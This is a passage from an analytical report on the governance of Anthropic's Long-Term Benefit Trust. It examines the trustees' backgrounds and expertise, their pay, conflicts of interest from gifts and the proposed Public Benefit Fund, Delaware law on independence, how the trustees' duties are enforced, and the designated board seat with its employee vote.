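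Stubbs had also been the senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the university's largest division, until shortly before he joined the Trust. In that job he helped arrange access to Claude and other models for its students and employees, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). The faculty's dean announced on October 1, 2026, that Stubbs was stepping down, and Anthropic named him a trustee on October 21.

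Leaving the adviser's job was sensible, because a trustee of an AI company should not be in charge of a university's dealings with it. But Stubbs kept his professorship and his seat on the faculty's generative AI committee. If the committee compares Claude with its competitors, he would have an obvious reason to stay out of the discussion. The choice of supplier could involve a lot of money, because Harvard plans to expand access to commercial AI models as part of a $150 million investment in research.

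Harvard and Anthropic have other links. Douglas Finkbeiner, the physicist who succeeded Stubbs as adviser, had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic. The Harvard Crimson noted that Cuéllar has sat since 2019 on the Harvard Corporation, the university's top governing board. An Anthropic executive therefore helps govern the university that employs a trustee. The practical risk is small, because a senior professor's job is very secure, but the connection shows that the trustees were again recruiting from a world that Anthropic's leaders knew well. It is unclear whether Cuéllar suggested Stubbs or even knew him.

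Stubbs declined to answer questions from The Harvard Crimson and referred its reporters to Anthropic. New trustees may do this to avoid making a mistake in their first week. But the Trust does not seem to have its own press office, and a trustee who disagreed with Anthropic could hardly rely on the company's press office to explain why.

### Stubbs's work for JASON

Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who have advised the US government on defense and technology since 1960. The Defense Department has long been one of its main sponsors, so Stubbs could end up advising the department that Anthropic sued. Nothing public suggests that he has worked on a JASON study involving Anthropic. But many JASON studies are classified, so outsiders might never learn of a conflict, and he might not be allowed to describe it to the other trustees.

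Like the Trust, JASON chooses its own new members. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried to add members it had chosen. JASON refused, and DARPA ended its funding. Another Pentagon office soon took over the funding. JASON could defend its right to choose its members partly because more than one agency valued its advice. Anthropic's trustees have no second company to turn to, but their legal power to elect directors does not depend on whether Anthropic wants their advice.

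### How the trustees' expertise changed

The table compares the first five trustees with the four serving in early December 2026. It groups them by main career, so it leaves out some of their knowledge of other fields.

| Field | September 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | Christiano | None |
| National security | Matheny | Fontaine |
| Global health and poverty | Bahl, Shah | Shah |
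| Effective altruist organizations | Robinson | None |
| Economics | None | Bernanke |
| Natural science | None | Stubbs |

The Trust gained an economist and a scientist and lost its only AI safety researcher. It lost more knowledge of AI risk than the table shows, because Matheny had also worked on the subject for years. Cuéllar briefly added legal expertise and experience with AI regulation, but the Trust lost both when he left.

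In 2023 Anthropic wrote that the trustees had expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. It listed the same four fields, in the same order, in its October 2026 filing for the stock market listing. But when Bernanke joined in July, Anthropic described the trustees' experience as covering global health, national security, law, policy and economics, but not AI safety.

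In its October filing, Anthropic wrote that the Trust "is intended to operate" as a body with these kinds of expertise. That phrase describes the Trust's design, so there may not be a trustee from every field. But an investor could easily assume from it that at least one trustee was an expert in AI safety.

Each of the four knows something relevant. Shah has had more than three years to learn from the company's safety reports. Fontaine leads an organization whose staff study the security risks of AI. Stubbs can read a technical paper and ask hard questions about its methods. But none of them has made a career of AI safety research, which involves studying how to control advanced AI systems or test them for dangerous behavior.

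Mowshowitz judged the Trust to be a body for good governance, not for AI safety. He predicted that the founders will largely run Anthropic for now and can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, but that the Trust will run the company once enough founders leave. If he is right, the lack of a safety expert among the trustees will matter more over time, because they might one day have to choose directors without the founders, several of whom have worked on AI safety for years.

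### The case for generalists

The trustees' main task is to choose and judge directors, so generalists may still suit much of the job. A safety researcher might understand a test result but not know how to question a chief executive about it.

A trustee's public standing could also help in a crisis. If the trustees removed directors over a dangerous model, Anthropic's executives, employees and investors would give their own accounts of what happened. Reporters and members of Congress would listen to Bernanke, a former Fed chair. The OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman in 2023 were much less well known and explained very little, and they quickly lost the argument in public. Bernanke also has little to gain from Anthropic's favor, since his reputation and career do not depend on it.

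But well-known people can also lend credibility to a company they do not understand well enough to oversee. The board of the blood-testing company Theranos included two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, and several other prominent former officials. Few of the directors knew much about laboratory testing, and they failed to discover that the company's technology did not work. Theranos deceived its board, which Anthropic is not known to have done, and its founder controlled nearly all the votes. Still, the case shows why overseers need some technical knowledge, even if they are famous and have good general judgment.

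The trustees could get both kinds of people by giving the empty fifth seat to an AI safety researcher. It would be hard to find one with few ties to Anthropic, because the field is small and many of its leading researchers work for AI companies, used to work for them or rely on funders who have invested in those companies. Christiano, the only such researcher to have served, had once shared a house with Dario Amodei. An academic who tests AI models without industry money might be the closest fit, but would know less about how Anthropic works internally.

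## What having no financial stake does and does not secure

Anthropic says none of the trustees owns any part of the company. That removes a strong reason to put profit ahead of safety, but a trustee could still want to please the company because of a fee, a friendship or a donation to their employer.

### What trustees do not have

In 2023 Anthropic called the trustees "financially disinterested." In January 2026 it wrote that new trustees "have no financial stake" in the company. It was most exact in July, when it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment and said that trustees hold no equity, do not share in profits and "are compensated only for their time and service."

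According to the 2023 announcement, the arrangement was meant to insulate the trustees from financial interest in Anthropic and to make them independent enough to weigh the public's interests. Keeping them from owning stock serves only the first aim directly.

None of these statements mentions the trustees' spouses or children, or their shares in companies that invested in Anthropic. Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the listing and Google 13.4%, so anyone with shares in either has an indirect interest in Anthropic. Millions of Americans own both through index funds, and federal ethics rules let officials keep diversified funds because each company is such a small part of the fund. That reasoning would not cover a trustee with several million dollars in Amazon shares, and Anthropic's short descriptions would not reveal such a holding.

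The assurance also covers only the trustees, not the directors they elect. Rijo lists equity plans and an agreement on directors' pay among the exhibits to Anthropic's registration statement. If Anthropic pays its directors partly in stock, as many companies do, they will have a financial stake in the company when they vote on a risky model.

### What trustees are paid

In its announcements about the Trust, Anthropic does not say how much the trustees are paid, who pays them, or who sets the amount. Anthropic probably pays them, because the Trust's special stock brings in no income and the trustees can already ask the company for the resources they need. Rules on pay would most naturally be in the published Trust agreement.

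The trustees' independence depends partly on who sets their fee. If executives set it, they could reward agreeable trustees. If the board set it, directors whom the trustees can remove would hold most of the votes. If the trustees set it themselves, nobody else would check whether it was too high.

The size of a trustee's fee also affects their independence. Directors of the largest American companies typically receive more than $300,000 a year, over half of it in stock. A trustee who earned a tenth of that could easily give it up in a dispute. But a trustee who runs a charity might hesitate to risk a fee of several hundred thousand dollars, which might rival their salary.

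Still, a fixed fee is much safer than stock because it gives a trustee a reason to keep the seat but no reason to want a higher share price. The other trustees decide whether to renew a trustee's term, so management cannot end the payments just by voting a critic out.

### What a small holding would be worth

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. By late October, according to KSL, the expected valuation was $1.5 trillion. Suppose that a trustee had owned one-thousandth of 1% of the company throughout. That holding would have risen from $9.65 million to $15 million, a gain of more than $5 million in five months. (The example ignores new shares issued in between, which would have shrunk the percentage slightly.)

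Suppose the trustee believes a new model is too dangerous to release, and expects a delay to cut Anthropic's value by 10%. Persuading the directors to delay would cost the trustee $1.5 million.

A much smaller holding could still be a distraction. Ten thousand shares cost $830,000 at the listing price of $83. They closed at $88.91 on the second day of trading, so their owner had gained $59,100.

An honest trustee might accept the loss, but money can also affect how people read evidence. In experiments in the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave students the same case file from a lawsuit over a traffic accident and assigned each student to one side. The students then guessed what a judge had awarded and earned a bonus for guessing accurately. In one experiment, students on the injured person's side guessed about $14,500 higher than their opponents. The gap was much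 smaller when students read the file before learning their side.

Safety tests often leave room for the same kind of disagreement. A trustee with $15 million in Anthropic stock might sincerely find the reassuring results more convincing. A trustee without stock can still misread the tests, but not because of money invested in the company. That is an advantage over Anthropic's founders, employees and investors, nearly all of whom have a financial stake in the answer.

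### Interest and independence in Delaware law

Delaware courts have long treated a financial interest and a lack of independence as separate problems. A director has an interest in a decision if it would bring them a personal benefit that the stockholders do not share. A director lacks independence if loyalty to someone else, or another outside influence, would keep them from deciding on the merits.

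These rules govern directors, not Anthropic's trustees, but they are a useful benchmark because judges have often had to decide whether people with no money at stake could judge their colleagues independently.

Courts rarely treat a director's ordinary stock as a conflict, because the director gains and loses along with every other stockholder. Anthropic nonetheless bars its trustees from owning its stock, because they must also weigh the interests of people who own none. But courts most often doubt a director's independence because of jobs, gifts and close relationships, and a ban on stock does not affect those.

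The best-known example is a 2003 case about the software company Oracle. Stockholders accused its chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other directors of selling shares in early 2001 because they knew bad results were coming. Oracle's board asked two new directors, the Stanford University professors Joseph Grundfest and Hector Garcia-Molina, to decide whether the company should pursue the claims. Neither had taken part in the sales or stood to gain from the decision. After a long investigation, they recommended ending the lawsuit.

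The judge, Leo Strine, rejected the recommendation because of the defendants' ties to Stanford. One, Michael Boskin, was a professor there and had taught Grundfest. Another, Donald Lucas, was a graduate who had given the university millions of dollars. Ellison had also given it millions through a foundation and had discussed giving far more.

The two professors had tenure, and Strine did not think they feared for their jobs. But he doubted they could easily accuse a colleague and two major benefactors of a serious wrong. He wrote that "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus," so the law should not assume that people care only about money.

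Strine did not find that the professors had acted in bad faith. He found that they had failed to prove their independence, a harder test than if the court had presumed it. A year later, after both sides had gathered evidence, he ruled for the defendants on the merits. The professors may therefore have reached the right answer, but because of their ties, stockholders could not rely on their judgment alone.

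Other rulings show that who bears the burden of proof can decide such cases. In 2004 the Delaware Supreme Court considered a claim that directors of Martha Stewart's company could not judge her fairly because they were her friends. In this case the stockholder had to raise doubt about the directors' independence, and the court held that moving in the same social circles and being friends in business was not enough.

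The court was more receptive in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The ice cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria bacteria, and three people had died. A stockholder wanted to sue its managers, including the chief executive, Paul Kruse. Whether the case could go ahead depended partly on one director, W.J. Rankin, who had worked at the company for 28 years and risen to chief financial officer with the Kruse family's support. The family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 for a local college, which named a building after Rankin.

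A lower court had thought Rankin independent, partly because he had once voted against Kruse on a question about the chief executive's powers. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that opposing someone on a point of governance is much easier than deciding to sue them. Similarly, for Anthropic's trustees, choosing a director the company did not suggest would be mild opposition, while removing directors to stop Dario Amodei from releasing a model would be closer to suing him.

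In March 2025 Delaware changed its corporation statute, mainly to make deals with insiders harder to challenge. If a listed company's board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence test, courts must now generally presume that the director is disinterested in a deal to which he or she is not a party. A stockholder can overcome this presumption only with substantial, specific facts showing a material interest or relationship. Being nominated by an interested person does not by itself disqualify a director under the statute.

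After the change, a relationship can still disqualify a director, as it could under the Oracle ruling. But exchange tests mostly cover jobs, payments and family, so a director with only friendships or shared institutions to disclose would now start with a strong presumption in their favor. Most of Anthropic's trustees would probably pass such a test, which would be some evidence of their independence but would not show whether they could bring themselves to oppose the founders.

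### Research on social ties

The judges in these cases relied on their sense of how people behave. Researchers have since tried to measure that behavior. In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), the finance scholars Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim studied the boards of the 100 largest American companies by revenue from 1996 to 2005. They first classified directors in the usual way, by financial and family ties. Then they looked for other links between each director and the chief executive, such as a shared university, military service, home region, academic field or industry. They counted directors with at least two such links as socially tied.

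By the usual definition, 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% still were once Hwang and Kim counted social ties. Companies whose boards were independent by both measures paid their chief executives significantly less, linked pay more closely to performance, and were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results.

This measure is crude because two people from the same region may never have met, and close friends may have nothing on the list in common. Christopher Stubbs and Dario Amodei, for example, both trained as physicists, which would count as one link. Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic founder, earned his doctorate in Harvard's physics department while Stubbs taught there, but neither fact shows a friendship.

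The study also could not prove that social ties caused the higher pay, since a powerful chief executive might obtain both a generous salary and a friendly board. Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate partly addressed this problem in 2012 by examining what happened when directors died or retired, because the chief executive does not usually control the timing. Using data on about 1,500 large American companies, they found that ties between directors and the chief executive lowered a company's value, especially where management faced few other checks. Companies with more of these ties also made more acquisitions that lost money for stockholders.

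Later work has challenged part of this view. Joseph Engelberg, Pengjie Gao and Christopher Parsons found in 2013 that well-connected chief executives earn more even at well-governed companies, which suggests that boards may be paying for useful contacts rather than doing favors. In 2015 Breno Schmidt found that friendly boards were associated with better acquisitions when a company could gain much from directors' advice, and with worse ones when it needed closer monitoring. One explanation for the benefit is that chief executives share more information with directors who are their friends.

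Schmidt's result fits the Trust best, because trustees both advise and monitor. Trustees who get along with the Amodeis may hear about a problem sooner but find it harder to act on it. But all of these studies measured pay, firings and profits at ordinary companies, and none tested whether an overseer would block a profitable product because it might be dangerous.

### The founders' and employees' money

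In the Oracle case, donations to the professors' university were part of the problem. People at Anthropic are about to give away far more money than Ellison did. The seven co-founders have promised 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price. Some reports, including a June Associated Press story in Fortune (2026), say the promise covers 80% of their wealth, but the difference is probably small while most of their wealth is Anthropic stock.

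Few conditions on these gifts are public. The founders, whose decisions the trustees oversee, can apparently choose the recipients and the timing. One-thousandth of $112 billion, or $112 million, would transform most charities and think tanks.

About half of Anthropic's employees also pledge equity to charity through a program in which the company matches their pledges, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The company's job advertisements once offered three shares for each one pledged, on up to half of an employee's equity grant. Later advertisements offered one for one, on up to a quarter of the grant.

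An ordinary employee's gift is unlikely to sway a trustee, because few employees have reason to care who is on the Trust. But employees' combined giving could make whole fields, such as global health or AI policy, depend on Anthropic's share price.

Some charities already own Anthropic stock. Rijo found two agreements that permanently give Dario Amodei the votes on charities' shares. The charities keep the financial benefit but cannot use the votes to question how he runs the company. The giving is also large enough to affect the company's accounts. Before the listing, Anthropic told prospective investors about a large non-cash expense, which Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, described as an early sign of the large sums about to reach nonprofits.

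Anthropic also gives smaller benefits, such as discounts on Claude for nonprofits and scientific institutions. In June it announced Claude Corps, a program that places paid fellows with at least 400 organizations, each of which also receives $10,000 and free use of Claude. Gifts of this size would hardly influence the head of a large institution, but they show how easily a trustee's employer could benefit from the company.

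Delaware courts do not assume that every donation compromises a director's independence. In 2005 a judge rejected a challenge to the independence of a JPMorgan Chase director who was president of the American Museum of Natural History, which had received money from the bank. The stockholders had not shown that the gifts were important enough to affect her decisions.

A 2021 paper by Ye Cai, Jin Xu and Jun Yang gives more reason for concern. They reported that chief executives earned about 9% more at companies that donated to charities linked to the companies' own independent directors. The relationship was stronger when the charity was linked to a director who helped set the chief executive's pay. Companies that make such donations may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the donations led to higher pay. But the directors in the study met the formal definition of independence,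 just as trustees who own no stock meet Anthropic's.

The New York Stock Exchange requires a listed company to disclose its donations to a charity if one of the company's independent directors is an executive of that charity and the donations in any of the past three years exceeded $1 million or 2% of the charity's revenue, whichever is greater. The rule does not apply to Anthropic's trustees because the company is listed on Nasdaq and they are not directors. Anthropic could easily promise similar disclosure, but the promise would need to cover gifts from the founders too, because most of the money will come from them.

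### The Public Benefit Fund

On October 18, 2026, Anthropic announced another possible source of gifts in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The company said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. The Fund might make large donations to nonprofits or directly pay groups of people, such as workers whom AI has harmed. It may not use any of its Anthropic stock for lobbying or political giving.

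At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 5% of the company would be worth $75 billion. Added to the founders' pledges and employees' donations, that 5% would bring the shares set aside for the public good to roughly 20% of the total.

The Fund could also grow faster than the company. The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. Suppose the baseline were $1.5 trillion and the company's value rose to $2.25 trillion. If the Fund had not yet spent anything, it could then own 7% of Anthropic, worth $157.5 billion, which is more than double the Fund's value at the baseline.

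Anthropic presents this as a way to share more of its gains with the public. It would also give every nonprofit hoping for a grant an unusually strong reason to welcome Anthropic's growth.

On October 21, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not yet disclosed who would oversee the Fund, who would receive money or what the baseline was. The company promised more details in the coming months.

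Anthropic wholly owns the Fund, a limited liability company, and the owner of such a company normally controls it. Unless Anthropic gives that power to someone else, its board and the executives the board puts in charge will have the final say over the Fund. Kahn notes that the Fund is separate from the Trust, so the trustees have no automatic role in its grants.

Anthropic said it chose a limited liability company over a charity because that form would allow different kinds of giving. Such a company also faces fewer disclosure rules than an American private foundation, which must publish a yearly return listing its grants. Tax law also restricts a foundation's dealings with insiders. Brian Mittendorf, who chairs the accounting department at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that payments outside conventional charity could make the Fund's public benefit harder to assess, according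 to EconoTimes.

Anthropic does not appear to have ruled out grants to the trustees' employers. All four current trustees work at nonprofits whose activities could fit the Fund's purpose. At the expected valuation, a grant of one-thousandth of the Fund would be $75 million, more than five times the combined total of the two large AI grants Open Philanthropy recommended for Richard Fontaine's think tank.

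Such a grant would matter most to Shah and Fontaine, who have to raise money for the organizations they run. Stubbs has tenure and Bernanke does not run Brookings, so neither would gain much personally. The Oracle case shows that tenure does not guarantee independence, but the professors in that case had to judge an accusation of wrongdoing against the donors themselves.

Trustees could also influence the company's giving. If the board approves grants, the directors whom the trustees elected might be deciding whether to give money to the employer of someone who controls their seats. The trustee would not need to ask for the grant, since the directors could guess that the trustee would welcome it.

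The simplest protection would be to bar the Fund from giving to any organization that employs a trustee. But this could harm patients in poor countries, who should not lose treatment because Shah, the head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is also a trustee. He could resign from the Trust before his charity accepted a grant, but the Trust would then lose its most experienced member.

A less drastic solution would be for an outside panel to judge any application from a trustee's employer and publish its reasons. Neither the trustee nor the directors would take part. The panel would need members whom Anthropic could not easily replace, or it would have the same problem. The founders could use the same panel for their own gifts.

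### Other ways to influence a trustee

The table compares five ways a trustee who owns no stock might still come to favor Anthropic, and estimates the strength of each by judgment rather than measurement.

| Source of influence | What is known | Likely strength | What is not publicly clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Trustees receive pay for their time and service, with no share of profits | Weak, unless the fee is large compared with a trustee's other income | The amount and who sets it, neither of which Anthropic's announcements give |
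| Later jobs | Cuéllar went straight from the Trust to a senior job at Anthropic | Strong for a trustee who wants such a job, and close to zero for one who does not | When his job talks began, and whether other trustees have had any |
| Gifts to an employer | Founders have pledged 80% of their equity, and the Fund may give to nonprofits | Potentially strong for trustees who run nonprofits | Whether their employers may receive money, and who would decide |
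| Social ties | The first trustees shared friends and funders with the founders, and later candidates such as Fontaine spoke with the Amodeis | Moderate, and probably weaker now than in 2023 | How close the current trustees are to the founders |
| Reputation | Anthropic publicizes each appointment and the trustee's achievements | Moderate, but can work for or against the company | Whether any trustee has threatened to resign in protest |

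Charitable gifts deserve the most attention because of their size and because a trustee can welcome them without feeling selfish. Many people who would refuse a personal payment would gladly accept money for vaccines or research. Their motives would be better, but they would still have a reason to stay on good terms with the donor.

Reputation is the hardest interest to judge. Trustees gain attention and access to a leading AI company, and may not want to give these up. They also publicly associate themselves with Anthropic's work. For example, the 2026 Public Benefit Report, Anthropic's assessment of its own progress, ends with a commentary from the Trust (Anthropic, 2026). A trustee who has publicly endorsed the company may find it awkward to say later that it has become dangerous.

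But trustees' reputations would also suffer if Anthropic caused a disaster that they had failed to prevent. Bernanke has more to lose from such a failure than from an argument with Daniela Amodei. Fear for their reputations motivates trustees most when outsiders can find out what they did. As long as their advice and votes stay private, a passive trustee runs little risk unless something goes badly wrong.

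### When having nothing at stake is a weakness

Companies give directors stock partly to make them work hard. A director who owns shares has a financial reason to read long documents, notice waste and confront a failing chief executive. Trustees lack this incentive because they have no financial stake in Anthropic, so a trustee who skips the reading loses no money.

Lack of time is a practical danger, because most of the trustees have demanding jobs elsewhere. Eliezer Fich and Anil Shivdasani reported in 2006 that companies were less profitable, and less likely to replace the chief executive after poor performance, when most of their outside directors held at least three directorships. But Laura Field, Michelle Lowry and Anahit Mkrtchyan found in 2013 that busy directors tended to add value at companies that had recently gone public, probably because their experience and contacts made them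 good advisers.

Anthropic has just gone public, so busy trustees may help it in the same way. But the company can hire advisers. Finding someone else to monitor its directors is much harder, and busy people seem to do that part of the job less well.

Another weakness is the trustees' limited knowledge, since none of them is currently an AI safety researcher. An executive defending a risky plan can call on experts who have worked on it for months. A trustee with only a few days to study it may give in because the experts sound confident, even with no tie to the company.

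Giving trustees stock would not solve these problems. It would encourage them to look for wasted money and missed sales, which ordinary investors already do, and discourage them from stopping a dangerous product that was selling well. Cash pay, protected time and a few expert staff who answered only to the trustees would help more. The staff would need a budget that management could not cut after an unwelcome report.

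People with no financial stake can also be too willing to impose costs on others. The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's had an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it in 2000. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Fortune (2026) reports that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value over the following months and that seven states pulled almost $1 billion of pension money out of the company. Unilever eventually spun off its whole ice cream business.

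The dispute probably caused only part of that loss. Unilever also warned about rising costs the week of the announcement, and its shares fell again in January 2022 when investors disliked its attempt to buy another company's consumer health business. Still, the ice cream directors could take a stand on principle at the expense of Unilever's stockholders.

Anthropic's trustees could do the same on a far larger scale, since a 10% fall in the company's value from $1.5 trillion would cost stockholders $150 billion. Causing that loss might be justified if it prevented a catastrophe, but it would be a terrible mistake if the trustees had misread a safety test. Owning no stock would make it easier for them to accept the loss, but it wouldn't help them judge whether the danger was real.

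## The trustees' duties and who can enforce them

A trustee who owns no Anthropic stock can still favor a friend, a donor or a future employer. Trustees' legal duties forbid some of this favoritism, and Delaware's courts can enforce those duties. But only a few parties can bring a case, and most of them have their own interest in what the trustees decide.

### What trustees owe

Trustees owe their duty to the Trust's purpose, which Morley and colleagues described in 2023 as including profit as well as the public's interests. Trustees therefore do not have to put safety above everything else, and they would be neglecting part of their duty if they ignored Anthropic's finances altogether.

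The duty covers only what trustees do. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in its October 2026 filing that the Trust and its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Someone harmed by a new Claude model could therefore hardly blame the trustees for approving its release. A complaint against them would have to concern their own work, such as electing a director or keeping a bad one.

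Even then, it is hard to prove that someone has failed to balance several aims. Trustees could defend electing a software executive on the grounds that commercial success pays for safety research, or a cautious scientist on the grounds that the public's interest comes first. They may also sincerely disagree about what benefits humanity. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston has pointed out that Ben Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superhuman AI. Endorsing a book does not mean accepting its conclusion. But a trustee who did accept it could argue that the Trust's purpose requires slowing Anthropic down, while a colleague could argue that humanity needs Anthropic in the lead, and few judges would want to settle that disagreement.

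Judges are more used to ruling on conflicts of interest. Trust law normally requires strict loyalty, and a court can cancel a decision that a trustee made for personal benefit even if the decision was otherwise fair. In a purpose trust, trustees owe this loyalty to the purpose. A trustee who voted for a director to please a future employer would probably violate this duty, even if the director turned out to be excellent.

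Delaware gives the people who write a trust agreement unusual freedom to narrow or remove most of these duties. They cannot excuse willful misconduct, but the state defines that narrowly as intentional wrongdoing such as fraud, and simply failing to mention a job offer might not qualify. How strictly the duty of loyalty binds Anthropic's trustees therefore depends on the wording of the Trust agreement.

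### Who can take a trustee to court

In most trusts, the beneficiaries can sue to enforce the trust. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so Delaware law lets the trust agreement authorize others to enforce it. Morley and colleagues explain that the Trust agreement gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough.

The general public has no such right. A state attorney general can sue on the public's behalf if the trustees of a charity break their duties, but the Trust is probably not a charity in the legal sense because its purpose includes profit. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation does answer to state attorneys general. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that the attorneys general still require the foundation to focus on safety and security, and that it keeps a veto on those issues. But a public enforcer can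 come under pressure too. Fried said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement should the company's structure get in the way of a stock market listing.

Anthropic is in the best position to sue because it has lawyers and regular contact with the trustees. But it would have much more reason to sue a trustee who was blocking a profitable model than one who was too friendly to management. If Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had voted on a director while negotiating his job at Anthropic, the company with the right to sue him would have been the one recruiting him. Anthropic's board also normally decides whether the company sues, and the trustees elect most of the board, so directors could be deciding whether to sue the people who can remove them.

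Stockholders do not depend on the trustees for their jobs, but a high ownership threshold could keep most of them from suing the trustees. If the threshold were 1% of Anthropic, for example, a group would have to own shares worth $15 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing. To sue the directors of a listed public benefit corporation for failing to balance its aims, stockholders need to own only 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price, $2 million worth was about 24,100 shares.

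Amazon and Google could meet a high threshold much more easily, since each owns more than a tenth of Anthropic. Their shares carry no vote on general matters but might still count, because Morley and colleagues describe the test in terms of equity. Both companies would be more likely to sue over lost profits than over neglected safety. Long-serving employees might pool their shares and sue over safety, but the defendants would be the people who choose most of their employer's directors.

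The other trustees may be the most useful enforcers, because they would often notice a conflict first. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about trusts and companies, can remove a trustee for breaching their duties, and a fellow trustee can generally ask it to. But the others would probably wait for the colleague's one-year term to end, which would be cheaper and more private.

A court would also struggle to put a dollar value on the harm from a biased vote. The Trust's stock has no economic rights, so the vote would cost the Trust no money. A judge could remove the trustee or perhaps cancel the vote, but by then a director elected through it might already have helped approve several new models.

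### Rules on disclosure, recusal and removal

Anthropic published the Trust agreement with its October 2026 registration statement. The other exhibits that Rijo lists include contracts on directors' pay, severance and legal protection, but no separate conflict-of-interest policy for trustees. Nasdaq requires listed companies to publish a code of conduct that deals with conflicts for directors, officers and employees, but not for trustees.

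Any binding rules on trustees' conflicts are therefore most likely in the Trust agreement. News coverage of the filing has focused on votes and money, so these rules are much less widely known than those on appointments. Trustees' departures and outside jobs suggest what to look for in them.

The main disclosure question is when a trustee must report a conflict, and to whom. If the rule covered only signed contracts, Cuéllar could have said nothing during early job talks. Richard Fontaine would not have to report a large gift to the think tank he runs if the rule covered only personal payments. The rule would also do more good if trustees had to disclose serious conflicts publicly, at least after the decision.

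How well recusal works depends on who decides that a trustee must step aside, since people tend to underestimate their own conflicts of interest. Recusal can also make a majority harder to reach. With four trustees, a majority is three. If one steps aside and the rule still counts all four, the other three must all agree. If the rule counts only those who vote, two of the three are enough. A small group might be tempted to let a conflicted trustee vote to avoid a deadlock.

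Removal rules could protect the public or weaken the trustees, depending on how easy removal is and who can start it. If the other trustees could remove someone only for proven misconduct, a trustee with a serious conflict of interest might refuse to leave until the term ended, but if they needed no reason, a majority could remove a dissenter at once. Letting Anthropic remove trustees would be even more worrying, because the trustees oversee the company.

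### How Anthropic controls what trustees know

The consultation rule gives Anthropic a say in who becomes a trustee, but the company's control over information may affect more decisions. Morley and colleagues write that Anthropic can refuse a trustee's request for information to protect customers' data, or if the effort or expense is clearly unreasonable and "manifestly exceeds the benefit" to the Trust.

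The wording on expense favors the trustees, because mere inconvenience would not be grounds for refusing a request. Knowing what to request is harder. If a safety team found a worrying result and management left it out of a report, the trustees might never know to ask about it.

The trustees can also get information from the directors they elect. Delaware law gives directors broad access to company records. Two of the Trust's choices, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's new safety and risk committee, according to Reuters in KSL. They could question safety staff directly. But directors must protect the company's confidential information, so they might not be free to tell the trustees everything.

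### The designated seat and the employee vote

Anthropic has its most direct check on the trustees over one of the four board seats they fill. The person in this seat is the "designated" director. 凤凰网, summarizing TechCrunch's report on the filing, describes a process that works as follows:

1. The trustees choose someone for the designated seat, or decide to remove the person in it without alleging misconduct.
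2. The board's nominating and governance committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits, approves or refuses.
3. If the committee refuses, it can send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

The employees would probably vote using a new kind of stock, Class E. Anthropic describes it as stock for employees other than the co-founders, which carries votes on only a few matters and no claim on profits. Amodei could help block the trustees' choice in the committee but, as a co-founder, would have no Class E vote in the next round. Rijo reports that employees who leave for a competitor lose this stock, so a safety researcher who quit to join a rival would also lose that vote.

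The trustees can fill three of the seven board seats freely, and the founders control the vote for three others. The designated director holds the seventh seat, which decides who has a majority. The Trust's majority therefore depends on a person whom either the committee or the employees must accept.

Suppose the trustees wanted to stop the release of a dangerous model, but the designated director supported the release. They could replace their other three directors at once, but the board might still approve the release by four votes to three. To prevent this, they would have to remove the designated director, and Amodei's committee could send the removal to the employees. The trustees could avoid that referral by alleging misconduct, but supporting a release in good faith is not misconduct, and the director could challenge a false accusation in court.

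The trustees' directors might try to replace the committee's members instead, since boards usually choose their own committees. But that would normally take a majority of the board, and in this example the designated director would have good reason to vote no.

How well the employee vote works as a safeguard depends on the employees, most of whom own Anthropic stock and could lose a lot of money in a long delay. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and many of them expected to sell shares soon. Anthropic's employees might similarly side with Dario Amodei, its chief executive.

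But many employees joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI, and some know its models far better than any trustee does. If they sided with the trustees, management would find it very hard to claim that outsiders had misunderstood the technology. OpenAI's directors had no comparable way to show that the staff supported them.

Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees can overrule the Trust on this seat, but that would require the committee to refuse the trustees' choice and enough employees to side with the committee. It also matters how quickly the vote must take place and who holds the seat in the meantime, because a model could be released before a slow vote finished.

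### What stockholders can change

A large enough supermajority of stockholders can amend the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the required share grows over time. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and a co-author, 2026) calls this power a "kill switch" and argues that the risk of guardians harming a company can explain why Anthropic adopted it. Even if stockholders never use it, it gives trustees a reason to avoid decisions that nearly all stockholders would oppose.

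Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Trust's special stock ends up with someone who does not share the trustees' duty. In that case, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, Reuters reports. However, they might owe their seats to someone who wanted them to do as little as possible to meet those obligations.

### Criticism before and after the filings

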